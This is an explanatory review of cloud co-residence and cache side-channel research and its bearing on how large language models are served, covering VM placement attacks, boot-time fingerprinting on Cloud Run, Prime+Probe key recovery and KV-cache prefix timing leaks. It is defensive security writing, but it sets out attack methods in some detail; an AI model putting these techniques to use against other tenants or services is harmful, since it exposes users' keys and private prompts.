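# What cloud co-residence and cache side-channel research teaches about serving AI models

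## How shared machines leak, and how AI models are served on them

A co-residence attack is an attempt by one cloud customer to learn another's secrets through a physical machine they share. The attacker runs an ordinary program, times its operations, and infers from the delays what the other customer is doing, without guessing a password or reading forbidden memory. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) began this research with a study of Amazon's EC2 service, and much of the later work has concerned cryptographic keys on ordinary processors. Companies that serve large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, now also process many customers' private text on shared machines, where graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. How far the older findings apply to these companies depends on what their customers share.

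### Virtual machines

A cloud provider rents out computers over the internet. The customer usually gets a virtual machine (VM), which has its own operating system and behaves like a complete computer but uses only part of a real one. Several VMs run on one server, above a program called the hypervisor. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the hypervisor is responsible for controlling access to the hardware, isolating the VMs while they run and connecting them through a virtual network.

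Sharing keeps prices down because the provider has already paid for the server and can add customers at little extra cost. At the time of the EC2 study, Amazon's smallest VM cost ten cents an hour and came with one virtual core and 1.7 GB of memory. Newer services divide machines more finely. Under function-as-a-service, a customer uploads a piece of code and the provider starts short-lived copies of it on demand, many to a machine. Such a workload typically stays on one host for between a few minutes and tens of minutes, according to Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*. Researchers call customers who share infrastructure "tenants", and two tenants are "co-resident" when their workloads run on the same physical machine.

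The hypervisor enforces rules about which VM may read or write which part of memory, and such rules can be very strong. *A survey of microarchitectural timing attacks and countermeasures on contemporary hardware* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel mathematically proven to keep programs out of each other's data. The proof does not cover timing, because processors rarely have a formal specification of how long their operations take. A tenant can therefore obey every access rule and still learn something about other tenants from timing.

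### Caches, and what a delay gives away

Main memory is slower than a processor core, so processors keep copies of recently used data in smaller, faster caches. An access is a hit if its data is in the cache. On a miss, the processor has to fetch the data from a slower cache or main memory. The figures below come from *A Look into Intel Xeon 6’s Memory Subsystem*, a test by the hardware site Chips and Cheese of a server chip that Amazon rents out. Conversions between cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) and nanoseconds assume the chip's top speed of 3.9 GHz.

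| Where the data is | Cycles | Nanoseconds | Which cores use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 cache | 5 | about 1.3 | one core |
| Level 2 cache | 16 | about 4 | one core |
| Level 3 (last-level) cache | about 130 | 33 | all cores on one of the chip's three dies |
| Main memory | about 510 | about 131 | all cores |

Access times vary considerably between chip designs. De Gelas (2019), in *AMD Rome Second Generation EPYC Review*, reported a level 3 cache latency of about 34 cycles on an AMD server chip and 46 on an Intel one. On all of these designs, reading from main memory takes much longer than a cache hit, and an ordinary program can measure the difference.

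A cache moves data in fixed blocks called lines, which are 64 bytes long on Intel's servers. The address of the data determines which set its line belongs to, and each set has a fixed number of slots for lines, called ways. The level 2 cache of the Intel Skylake-SP chips that Zhao and colleagues studied has 1,024 sets of 16 ways, so it holds 1,024 × 16 × 64 bytes, or 1 MB. The lowest six bits of an address select the byte within the line, and the next ten select the set. If sixteen lines fill a set and the core reads a seventeenth that belongs there, the cache must evict one of the sixteen, even if the other sets are empty.

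The last-level cache works the same way but is larger, with 57,344 sets on the biggest version of that chip. Because all the cores share it, one tenant's data may evict a line that belongs to another. The other tenant's next read of that line is slow, which is evidence that someone used the same set. The Prime+Probe technique uses this effect. A related technique, Flush+Reload, needs memory pages shared by the attacker and victim, and clouds have disabled such sharing between tenants.

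Knowing which set a program touched can reveal information about a secret if the program's choice of address depends on that secret. Suppose a program uses a secret key to compute which entry to read from a table of 256 four-byte entries. The table fills 1,024 bytes, which is 16 lines of 16 entries each if it starts at a line boundary. An observer who learns which line the program read has narrowed 256 possibilities to 16, and so knows four of the eight bits of the entry number. Combining such partial knowledge from many runs with different inputs can reveal the key. Other tenants also use the cache, so the attacker has to separate the victim's accesses from theirs, usually by repetition and statistics.

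Processors also cache address translations. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones by consulting tables in main memory. A full lookup is slow, so a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recent results. The TLB leaks in much the same way as a data cache. If a neighbor's activity evicts a translation, the next use of that page takes longer. This reveals memory use less precisely than a data cache does, because one translation covers a whole page (4 kB in the standard size), while a cache line covers 64 bytes.

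Ge and colleagues adopt a more general definition, in which a timing channel exists wherever the relative speed of two clocks depends on something that should be hidden. A clock can be any sequence of events, such as ticks of a real clock, completed instructions or arriving network packets. Words arriving one after another from a language model would also qualify, so an attacker may not need to be anywhere near the processor.

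How much a co-resident attacker can observe depends on which parts of the machine the provider lets tenants share. According to the survey, the components closest to a core (its execution units, level 1 and 2 caches and TLB) yield the most precise information but are the easiest to protect, because a provider can refuse to put two tenants on one core. The last-level cache serves a whole chip. Memory controllers and the links between chips serve the whole machine, and as of 2016 attacks on these had mostly just slowed the victim down. According to *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives each VM its own cores, except for a cheaper "burstable" class, and never shares level 1 caches between VMs. Whether two VMs share a level 3 cache depends on the processor and the size of the VM. An attacker on a modern cloud will therefore usually be on a different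 core from the victim and has to use shared components further from the core.

### Side channels and covert channels

In a side channel, an honest program leaks a secret by accident because its timing or memory use depends on that secret. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to get around a rule that forbids them to communicate. One deliberately produces an effect, such as a change in timing, and the other reads it. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) distinguishes storage channels, which use something that software can read directly, from timing channels. System designers have shown that they can remove storage channels completely, but timing channels remain an open problem. Covert channels matter mainly where a system's owner distrusts the programs running on it, as in military systems with several levels of secrecy. An ordinary cloud customer has more reason to worry about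 side channels.

In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used one hardware effect to build both a covert channel and a side channel between two GPUs in the same server. For the covert channel, a cooperating program on the second GPU wrote to many pages of memory to send a 1 and paused to send a 0, transmitting 20 bits per second almost without error. For the side channel, they applied the same measurement to a language model that was not cooperating. This revealed how long the model spent generating, and therefore roughly how long its answer was, but not the words.

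A covert channel's speed is thus a poor guide to what an attacker could steal, although researchers often use it as one. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 83 attack papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 for 19 kinds of benchmarking flaw, and found an average of 5.72 in each. Some papers omitted the error rate, and others tested on a single platform or only under highly controlled conditions. The review also warns that results from a quiet laboratory machine are not comparable with results from a busy cloud. That warning applies to most of the numbers in this field, including those for GPUs.

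### Placement and extraction

Ristenpart and colleagues divided the attack into two steps, placement and extraction. In placement, the attacker gets a VM onto the victim's physical machine. On EC2 in 2009, an attacker who spent a few dollars had a 40% chance of doing this in some scenarios. In extraction, the attacker uses the shared hardware to learn something confidential. The chance of success is the chance of placement multiplied by the chance of extraction after placement, so a defense that brings either close to zero is enough.

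In later work on last-level cache attacks, Zhao and colleagues divide extraction, the step after placement, into three stages: preparing to monitor a large number of cache sets, finding the few that the victim uses in a way that depends on the secret, and recording activity in those. The attacker has to complete all three while the two workloads share a machine. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud vendors as skeptical that an attacker can reach the right machine or that a useful signal would survive the noise there.

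In the usual threat model, the provider is honest and the attacker is another customer. The attacker can rent VMs and run any software in them, but has no special privileges or inside help. Ristenpart and colleagues left out dishonest staff and break-ins to the provider's management systems because they considered these risks common to all outsourcing. They also distinguished attackers who will take any victim of a certain kind from those who target one particular service. Targeting a particular service is harder and more expensive, mostly because the attacker has to get a VM onto the same physical machine as that service.

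### How a language model answers a request

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, with many tokens in parallel. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes prefill as limited by computation speed and decode as limited by memory speed. Users experience the two phases as different waits, and *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026) gives their standard names, time to first token and time between tokens.

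To produce each token, the model has to relate it to all the earlier ones. For every earlier token it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in each of its layers. Computing them afresh at every step would be wasteful, so the server stores them in the KV cache. Despite the name, this is no hardware cache: software decides what goes into it and how long it stays. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size for one request as

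2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units of the model's attention mechanism), D the length of each head's list, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. A typical model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, 8 such heads and lists of 128 two-byte numbers. That comes to 320 KiB per token, about 5,000 cache lines of an ordinary processor. A prompt of 128K tokens takes 40 GiB, half the memory of a widely used data-center GPU, before counting the model itself.

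Memory on this scale is too expensive to leave idle, so serving software divides the KV cache into blocks, usually of 16 to 32 tokens according to *Tutti* (2026), and allocates them as a request grows. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the vLLM serving engine, based this design on how operating systems divide memory into pages. Blocks also make it easy to reuse work when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, because the server can point to the existing blocks and skip that part of prefill. This is called prefix caching, and where it works across customers, it can reveal what another customer has asked.

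Servers also process many requests together. Under continuous batching, the software replaces finished requests with waiting ones after every decode step. All the requests in the batch share one pool of memory blocks. When the pool runs out, the software suspends some requests and reclaims their memory, then later recomputes or reloads what was lost. Long prompts also delay other requests, so many engines split prefill into chunks and run decode steps in between. One customer's waiting time therefore depends partly on other customers' requests. A large service runs many copies of the model, and a router picks one for each request, sometimes favoring a copy that already holds the beginning of the prompt.

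The hardware is organized roughly like an ordinary computer. A GPU has dozens of processing blocks or more, each with its own level 1 cache, and they all share a level 2 cache. The GPU also has its own memory, which Li and colleagues put at 40 to 192 GB. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang found three levels of TLBs on NVIDIA's A10, the last of which serves the entire chip. Clouds can divide one GPU among several VMs. NVIDIA's vGPU usually gives the VMs turns of some milliseconds each, and its MIG splits certain GPU models into fixed slices. The GPU sits in a server beside a host CPU with larger, slower memory, to which serving software may move parts of the KV cache. Tenants who each have their own GPU can still share that host memory and its controller.

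### What an attacker can reach

An attacker on an AI service can hold one of two positions, and they have little in common beyond the use of a clock.

In the first, classic case, the attacker runs code on the victim's machine. Jin and colleagues study an attacker who rents a VM with a share of the victim's GPU. In the work by Song and colleagues, the attacker has a whole GPU next to the one running the victim's model and never sends that model a request. Such an attacker chooses which addresses to read and can detect timing differences of tens of nanoseconds. Both papers assume that the attacker has already managed to get placed on the victim's machine.

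In the second position, the attacker only sends requests to a model that others also use. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this attacker can use any number of accounts, carefully time and repeat prompts, and measure the time to the first token and to each token after it, but cannot run code on the servers or read their memory. The attacker doesn't need to place a VM because the service already brings customers' requests together, although the router still decides which copy of the model handles a probe. Timing measurements are far less precise than in the first position, but the differences to be measured are also far larger. Chu and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 73% in the time to first token when the server can reuse earlier work.

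A defense against attackers who run code on the same server may not stop attackers who are customers of the same service, and vice versa. An AI company can keep out the first kind by filling whole servers with its own software and letting no outsider run code there, but its customers still share a KV cache and a queue. Giving each customer a separate KV cache would not stop a program on a neighboring GPU from timing the host memory. Chu and colleagues explicitly exclude side channels other than the timing of the service's responses, while the attacker in Song and colleagues' work has no access to the victim's service.

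## Getting onto the victim's machine: placement attacks and how clouds hardened

To time a victim's use of shared hardware, an attacker first has to get a workload onto the same physical machine. The provider chooses the machine for each workload and keeps its placement rules private, so the attacker has to infer those rules from outside, launch workloads that exploit them, and test whether any landed beside the victim. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2008, mostly using their own accounts as victims. Providers have made the attack harder since then, but it never became expensive.

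### Mapping EC2 in 2008

Ristenpart and colleagues began by mapping Amazon's internal network. Each EC2 VM had a public internet address and an internal one for use within the data center, and any customer inside the data center could use Amazon's name service to look up the internal address from the public one. The US region had three availability zones (groups of machines with separate power and networking) and five sizes of VM. The researchers launched 20 VMs for each of the 15 combinations. Each zone had its own range of internal addresses, and within a zone the different sizes mostly had separate blocks. When a second account launched VMs in one zone 39 hours later, it received 100 addresses, 55 of which the first account had held. An attacker who looked up a victim's internal address could therefore work out the zone and size of the victim's VM and request VMs with the same settings.

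The attacker next had to tell whether a new VM had landed on the victim's machine. On every EC2 machine a privileged VM called Dom0 carried the network traffic of all the others, and its address appeared when a customer traced the route of a packet. Two VMs behind the same Dom0 address were presumably on the same machine. To check this, the researchers built a covert channel through the hard disk. One VM read from random places on the disk to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0, while the other timed its own reads. In three trials they found 31 pairs of VMs with matching Dom0 addresses, and each pair sent a five-bit message in both directions. Of the 62 messages, 60 arrived correctly and two had one wrong bit each. The two errors came from different pairs, and both pairs' messages in the other direction arrived correctly, so the address test had produced no false matches. The test also required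 at most two packets to the victim, which made it hard to notice.

The simplest attack was to keep launching VMs and see where they landed. The researchers scanned public web servers and selected 1,686 that, according to their map, were small VMs in one zone. They launched 1,785 VMs of their own there over 18 days and shared a machine with 141 of the targets, or 8.4%. More launches would not have helped much, because all 1,785 VMs had landed on just 78 machines and the first 510 had already reached 90% of those 141 targets.

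Amazon was evidently placing new VMs on the same few machines repeatedly. This limits an attacker who wants wide coverage, but it helps one who can launch soon after a particular victim, because VMs that different customers started at about the same time often shared a machine. EC2 also never put two VMs from one account on the same machine, so 20 launches from one account reached 20 different machines. The researchers started one victim VM and, within five minutes, launched 20 probes from another account. They ran this test ten times at each of three times of day, and each set of ten put a probe on the victim's machine four times. The well-known 40% figure is therefore 12 successes in 30 attempts, all against the smallest VM size. In a longer test, probes did as well when launched two days after the victims as when launched early, so speed was not essential.

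An attacker usually cannot control when a victim starts a VM, but many services add VMs automatically when traffic rises, so a burst of requests might create new targets. The researchers also tried the method on demonstration servers that two companies, RightScale and rPath, would start for any visitor. They got a VM onto the same machine as a RightScale server on both attempts and an rPath server on one of two. They suspected that the other rPath server's machine had no room left.

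They expected hiding internal addresses to slow a determined attacker but not stop one. They recommended letting customers pay for machines that hold only their own VMs. A customer would then leave at most part of one machine unused for each VM size, a small cost for anyone who rents many machines.

### What Amazon changed

Amazon responded by hiding parts of its network. In 2015, *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud*, by Xu, Wang and Wu, reported that Dom0 no longer appeared in any traced route. Amazon had also hidden other steps of the routes, so two VMs could look directly connected without sharing a machine. One small VM looked directly connected to more than 60 others, far more than would fit on its server.

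Placement had also become less predictable. VMs of the same size in the same zone still tended to have nearby addresses, but much less so than in 2008, and launching at the same moment as the victim was hardly better than launching four hours later. Xu and colleagues had to launch 300 to 400 probes to share a machine with one chosen VM. In 2008, a round of 20 probes had a 40% chance of success, which means about 50 probes on average, so the effort had grown six- to eightfold. They gave up on two other targets after more than 1,000 probes each. Some of the added difficulty may reflect the cloud's growth. The 2008 study found 78 machines that hosted small VMs, while Xu and colleagues counted at least 59 racks of such machines.

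The biggest change was the virtual private cloud, a network that gives each customer's VMs internal addresses that other customers cannot look up. About 17% of the running VMs in the region used one. A private network hides a VM but does not move it to a separate machine, so attackers could still try to land beside it. Xu and colleagues estimated a target's zone and size from network delays, which worked 77.8% of the time. They then launched matching probe VMs and discarded those whose routes or delays did not fit. This got them onto the same machine as 18 of 40 targets, sometimes after more than 1,000 probes and many hours. They confirmed each hit with a covert channel, which requires the victim's cooperation, so a real attacker would have needed another way to confirm.

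The researchers never managed to share a machine with a large VM. They attribute this to each machine holding only one to four large VMs, which leaves little room for an attacker's VM. They also tried less with large VMs, recording 2,200 VMs of the smallest type but only 120 of the two larger types in their newest series.

### Three clouds compared

Private networks had also broken the older co-residence tests on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Packets between two customers now took a route through the data center even if both VMs were on one machine, so short travel times no longer revealed co-residence. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, by Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, replaced the network tests with one based on main memory. The processor briefly blocks other memory traffic during certain operations on data that straddles two cache lines. One VM performs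 these operations while the other checks whether its own memory reads slow down. On EC2 and Google's cloud, reads took more than twice as long if the VMs shared a machine. The test works even if the VMs run on different processor chips in that machine.

One version of the test needs no help from the victim. The attacker's VM blocks memory traffic while a second computer requests pages from the victim's website. In a trial on EC2, the average response time rose from 4.7 to 10.6 milliseconds when one of three web servers shared the attacker's machine. With nine servers behind the same address, the effect was too diluted to detect.

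To judge how well the clouds' placement rules resisted attack, Varadarajan and colleagues compared them with random placement. If a victim's v VMs occupy v of N machines and the attacker's VMs number a, the chance that at least one lands on a victim's machine is 1 − (1 − v/N)^a. They set N to 1,000 and ran at least 190 trials per cloud between December 2014 and February 2015. The table gives some of their most successful launch plans, with costs averaged over all runs of the same size.

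| Cloud | Victim and attacker VMs | Attacker's delay | Measured success | Success under random placement | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 10 and 10 | none | 100% | 10% | $0.49 |
| EC2 | 20 and 20 | 5 minutes | 88% | 33% | $0.52 |
| EC2 | 20 and 20 | 4 hours | 100% | 33% | $0.52 |
| Google | 30 and 30 | 1 hour | 100% | 60% | $1.87 |

The comparison favors the clouds, because even Amazon's smallest data centers reportedly had about 50,000 servers. At that size, random placement would give 10 attackers a 0.2% chance against 10 victims. However, the researchers repeated most configurations no more than nine times and used one victim account per cloud. They acknowledged that this account might have been unlucky if the providers' placement rules depend on the account.

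These success rates look much better for the attacker than Xu and colleagues' 300 to 400 probes, partly because a match with any one of 10 to 30 victims counts as success in the table, while Xu and colleagues targeted one particular VM. Placement rules also differed between clouds, and an attacker would have to discover them. On EC2, VMs launched at exactly the same time never shared a machine, the reverse of the 2008 finding, whereas on Azure a simultaneous launch worked best.

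### Google Cloud Run

Function-as-a-service customers have less influence over placement than VM customers because they cannot pick an availability zone or a processor model. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Cloud Run in *Everywhere All at Once*. A Cloud Run customer can start hundreds of instances (copies of a function) within minutes. Testing every pair among 800 instances for co-residence would require 319,600 tests, which the researchers estimated would take about nine hours and cost about $645. They therefore needed a way for each instance to identify the machine it was running on.

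Cloud Run's default sandbox hides the machine's network address and how long it has been running. It did not hide the timestamp counter, a register in the processor that starts at zero when the machine boots and then counts up at a fixed rate. Dividing the counter by its frequency gives the time since boot, and subtracting that from the current time gives the moment of boot:

boot time = current time − counter / frequency.

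For example, if the counter reads 1.728 × 10^15 and runs at 2 GHz, the machine booted 864,000 seconds ago, or ten days. Machines rarely boot in the same second, so the boot time and processor model work together as a fingerprint. Zhao and colleagues checked the fingerprints against a covert channel that tested instances in groups. In 14 of 15 experiments, the fingerprints sorted all 800 instances by machine correctly, and in the other they were nearly perfect. The computed boot time drifts because the nominal frequency is slightly wrong on most machines, but it took about two days for a tenth of the fingerprints to change.

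The fingerprints let the researchers follow machines over time and reconstruct Google's placement rules. In one data center, Cloud Run placed 800 instances of a service on 75 machines, with ten or eleven on most of them. Later launches from the same account went to nearly the same machines, which the researchers call the account's base hosts. Other accounts had different base hosts. If demand for a service was repeatedly heavy within about half an hour, Cloud Run began to place its instances on additional machines, called helper hosts. Launching 800 instances six times at ten-minute intervals spread one service over 264 machines.

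An attacker who did not know this would usually fail. When the researchers launched 4,800 instances without preparation, they shared machines with none of the victim's instances in four of six combinations of data center and victim account. In the other two they reached 81% and 100%, because the attacker and victim happened to share base hosts. The researchers then used the same number of instances, but first drove up demand for each of six services so that Google would spread the instances across more machines. The attacker now shared machines with 98% and nearly 100% of the two victims' instances in the first data center, 61% and 90% in the second, and all of them in the third.

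The second data center, us-central1, was the largest. There the attacker was present on 904 of at least 1,702 machines at once, for about $23. Under Cloud Run's newer VM-based sandbox, coverage ranged from 41% to 97%. In a companion study, the same group later extracted key material on Cloud Run.

Account limits make the attack harder than its low price suggests. Providers restrict new accounts, in some cases to ten instances per service, and raise the limit only after months of steady use. An attacker would have to prepare accounts well in advance or obtain established ones.

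Google received the report in August 2023, classified the finding as an abuse risk and gave it to its Trust & Safety team. Modern processors can remove the fingerprint by giving each VM a shifted and rescaled counter, with no loss of speed. In the older sandbox, which does not use a VM, the operating system would have to intercept every reading of the counter, which would slow down programs that check the time constantly, such as some databases.

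### Can a scheduler keep strangers apart?

*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) presents a general procedure for working out the rules of a scheduler, the program that assigns workloads to machines. The attacker calls one function repeatedly and records which machines run it. After the provider shuts down the idle copies, the attacker does the same with an identical second function. In a third round, the attacker varies settings such as the software packages the function needs. The pattern of machines shows whether the scheduler reuses machines, spreads work out under load, or groups functions by customer or by configuration.

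On Microsoft's Azure Functions, a single function never ran on more than four machines, but functions in separate applications went to separate machines. Shao and colleagues created 64 applications from one account and sent each a burst of calls. They reached 230 machines on average and, in all five attempts, matched at least one to a machine running their victim account's functions, for less than $25 including preparation. They identified machines by boot time alone, which had been almost perfect on Cloud Run, but they did not measure its accuracy on Azure, so these matches are less certain. Microsoft did not classify the finding as a vulnerability, saying it already had defenses against side channels. That response relies entirely on preventing attackers from extracting information once they share a machine with a victim.

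In simulations of a 1,000-machine cluster, every launch method the researchers tried against a random scheduler worked, even though random placement leaves no rule to exploit. Each new function is placed at random, so an attacker who keeps launching eventually covers the cluster. Predictable placement limits the machines an attacker can reach without knowing the placement rule, as the failed launches on Cloud Run showed, but an attacker who knows the rule can use it to target the victim. One simulated scheduler grouped functions by the packages they use. Attackers who copied the victim's packages succeeded almost every time, while those who used methods designed for other schedulers never did.

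Their proposed alternative, Double-Dip, tries to keep each customer on as few machines as possible. It first looks for a machine with enough room where the customer is already active. If there is none, it chooses the machine with the fewest different customers. In a simulation with 100 machines, five attacker accounts found the victim 5.6% of the time under Double-Dip and 49.5% of the time under a scheduler modeled on Cloud Run's. With 50 accounts, the figures were 30.6% and 100%. The loss of speed was small. In a test on 50 real machines with 50 users, the share of calls that found a function already loaded was within 0.4% of the share under the Cloud Run model.

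In *Kumo*, a follow-up simulator by several of the same researchers (Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2026), Double-Dip did even better, allowing no co-residence at all. Random placement allowed a great deal and also forced more functions to start from scratch. But the simulator's Double-Dip avoids machines that the same customer used recently, which is nearly the opposite of the original rule, so this result does not confirm the earlier one. The simulated cloud also had 512 machines for about 200 customers, enough to give each customer their own. When a cloud has more customers than machines, some customers must share, and a scheduler can only reduce how many others each one shares with. Guaranteeing no co-residence still requires a dedicated machine, which in the comparison by Shao and colleagues cost more than ten times as much as running the same small workload as a function.

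### How the odds grow with the number of replicas

A service with heavy traffic runs as several replicas, or identical copies, and each gives an attacker another chance. Suppose the attacker is present on a of a data center's N machines, and the provider puts each of the victim's v replicas on a machine chosen at random. A single replica avoids the attacker with probability 1 − a/N. All v of them avoid the attacker with probability (1 − a/N)^v, so the chance of at least one match is

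1 − (1 − a/N)^v.

In us-central1, a was 904 and N was at least 1,702, so a/N was about 0.53. The attacker would have a 53% chance against a service with one replica, 78% with two and about 98% with five. The researchers counted only the machines they saw, so the true chances under random placement could be somewhat lower. Varadarajan and colleagues used the same formula with the roles of attacker and victim exchanged. The two versions give nearly the same results for small shares of a large cloud.

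Cloud Run's placement was not random, so the measurements differ from the formula. The attacker occupied about 53% of the machines in us-central1 but shared a machine with 61% of one victim's instances and 90% of the other's. Replicas from one account also tend to run together on that account's base hosts, so the attacker is likely to reach or miss them together, and five replicas on the same machine give the attacker only one chance.

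### Placement when the victim is an AI model

If an AI company's VMs fill whole GPU servers, an attacker can't place a VM on the same machine. This was already true of the largest ordinary VMs in 2008. Ristenpart and colleagues inferred that each VM of the two largest sizes had its own machine, and they never saw two such VMs share one. Xu and colleagues failed to place their VMs alongside large VMs, but this is weaker evidence because up to four of those could fit on a machine.

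A VM with one GPU, or part of one, can share its server with neighbors, as the GPU attacks by Song and Jin's groups assume. The placement results above all come from VMs and functions on ordinary processors, so they don't measure the success rate for GPU rentals. A data center has fewer servers with a particular GPU than ordinary servers, which makes N smaller and should make a match more likely. But each probe costs more. In the 2015 study, 20 EC2 VMs cost a total of 52 cents for an hour. At $2 an hour each, 20 GPU probes would cost $40, and the 400 that Xu and colleagues sometimes needed would cost $800.

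Large AI services run many replicas, which makes an attacker more likely to share a machine with at least one, but what the attacker gains depends on the secret. If every replica holds the same cryptographic key, the attacker needs to share a machine with only one. Customers' prompts are spread across the replicas, so an attacker beside one replica can learn only about the requests it handles. If an attacker is on 1% of the machines and a service has 100 randomly placed replicas that split traffic equally, the attacker has a 63% chance of sharing a machine with at least one replica. On average, though, the attacker could observe at most 1% of the traffic, the same as if the service had a single replica. To follow a particular user, the attacker would also have to know which replica serves that user.

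Someone who attacks through a shared model endpoint, the address to which all customers send their requests, doesn't need a placement step. Their probe only has to reach a replica that can reuse the victim's KV cache. A router that favors replicas already holding the beginning of a prompt would help the attacker, because it would send a correct guess of the victim's prompt to the right replica. The package-based scheduler similarly put attackers next to victims whose packages they had copied.

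## Reading a neighbor's activity from the processor cache

An attacker who shares a machine with a victim still needs a way to extract information, and the processor cache is the best-studied one. Two techniques, Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload, let one program find out which parts of memory another is using. Researchers have used both to recover cryptographic keys. Between 2006 and 2024, they extended these attacks from programs under one operating system to programs run by different customers of a commercial cloud on separate cores.

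### Prime+Probe

Prime+Probe comes from *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* (2006), by Osvik, Shamir and Tromer. In the prime step, the attacker fills the cache with their own data. The victim then runs, and the lines it loads push out some of the attacker's. In the probe step, the attacker rereads their data, timing each cache set separately. If a set is slow, the victim has probably used it. The attacker times only their own reads and never touches the victim's memory. The probe also refills the cache, so it doubles as the prime step of the next round.

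A longer version, *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (2009), by Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, compares Prime+Probe with a simpler method in which the attacker empties one cache set and times the victim's whole encryption. That timing also includes the victim's other work, such as system calls, and the method recovered keys only from an artificial test service. Prime+Probe is less sensitive to such noise and measures every cache set from a single encryption.

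The target was AES, a standard cipher, with a 16-byte key. Fast AES software looks up precomputed results in tables like the 256-entry one described earlier, so each cache line it reads reveals the top four bits of an entry number. In the first of AES's ten rounds, each entry number is the XOR of one message byte and one key byte. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so anyone who knows the message byte can use those four bits to work out the top four bits of the key byte. If the message byte begins with 0011 and the entry number with 0110, the key byte begins with 0101.

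One encryption does not directly reveal a key byte, because its first nine rounds read each table 36 times and touch most of the table's 16 lines. The attacker instead works by elimination, using each guess at a key byte to predict a line that the victim will read. The victim always reads that line if the guess is right, but leaves it untouched in about 10% of encryptions if the guess is wrong, since the other 35 reads all miss it with probability (1 − 16/256)^35 ≈ 0.104. With perfect measurements, a few dozen suitable samples would rule out every wrong guess. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker averages the probe times for each guess and picks the guess with the highest average.

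This gives half the key. The other half comes from the second round, where each entry number depends on several key bytes. Four of the second-round formulas each leave 65,536 combinations of missing bits, few enough for a computer to test them all.

On an AMD Athlon 64 processor, the attack needed 300 encryptions to recover a full key from the OpenSSL cryptography library if the attacker knew how memory addresses mapped to the cache, and 8,000 if not. Tromer and colleagues also attacked an encrypted Linux disk partition. A user who could write to just one file could recover the key to the whole partition after 800 writes, with 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis. That test assumed the attacker knew the address mappings, and it used an encryption mode that suited the attack. The researchers expected the recommended mode to be harder to attack.

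The processor fetches data ahead of time and reorders reads, which distorts the timings. To prevent this, the researchers arranged their data as a linked list, in which each item contains the address of the next, so the processor could not start a read until the previous one finished. When they did not know where the victim's tables were, they tried every possible position and kept the one with the strongest signal.

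### Square, multiply and the bits of a key

Many later attacks targeted RSA and ElGamal, two public-key systems. To decrypt a message with either, a program raises a number to a secret exponent and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large modulus. The exponent is hundreds or thousands of bits long, which makes it far too large for the program to multiply the number by itself one step at a time. The standard shortcut, square-and-multiply, goes through the exponent's bits from left to right. For every bit, it squares the current result, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies by the original number.

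Suppose the secret exponent is 13, which is 1101 in binary, and call the original number b. The program starts from 1.

| Bit | Function calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | square, multiply | b |
| 1 | square, multiply | b^3 |
| 0 | square | b^6 |
| 1 | square, multiply | b^13 |

An observer who sees only the order of the calls gets square, multiply, square, multiply, square, square, multiply. Each square starts a new bit, which is 1 if a multiply comes next and 0 otherwise. The observer reads off 1101 without seeing any of the numbers.

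The order of the square and multiply operations leaks through the cache because a processor fetches a program's instructions, as well as its data, through the cache. The square and multiply functions are at different addresses and occupy different cache lines. Real programs also call a third function after each step to compute the remainder, and an attacker can watch for that too.

### From one virtual machine to another

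*Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2012) describes the first use of such a leak to steal a key from another VM on a multi-core machine. The machine ran the Xen hypervisor, which Amazon's EC2 also used. The victim VM used GnuPG, an email encryption program, to decrypt messages with an ElGamal key whose secret exponent had 457 bits. The attacker used Prime+Probe on the level 1 instruction cache. Each core has its own, so the attacker and victim had to take turns on the same core.

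Xen normally switched between VMs every 30 milliseconds. The victim's calculation took about 200 milliseconds, so the attacker would have had fewer than ten chances to observe it. However, Xen gave priority to a virtual processor that had just received an interrupt, so that it could respond quickly. The attacker's VM used one virtual processor to repeatedly interrupt another, which woke up, probed the cache and gave the core back. The attacker could therefore measure the cache about every 16 microseconds, or roughly 12,000 times per calculation.

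The measurements were noisy, partly because Xen uses the cache whenever it switches VMs. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on an identical machine under their control, where the victim program signaled each operation before performing it. The classifier correctly labeled 91% of squares, 92% of multiplies and 97% of remainder steps. Each operation spanned several measurements, so a second statistical model could correct isolated errors. For example, a single "multiply" in a run of "square" labels was probably a mistake.

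Xen also moved VMs between cores, so the attacker caught only fragments of the calculation, mixed with unrelated activity. About half the bits of a random key are 1, so a genuine fragment contains about two squares for every multiply. The researchers discarded recordings with a very different ratio. They then joined overlapping fragments, much as biologists assemble DNA sequences, and settled disagreements between fragments by majority vote.

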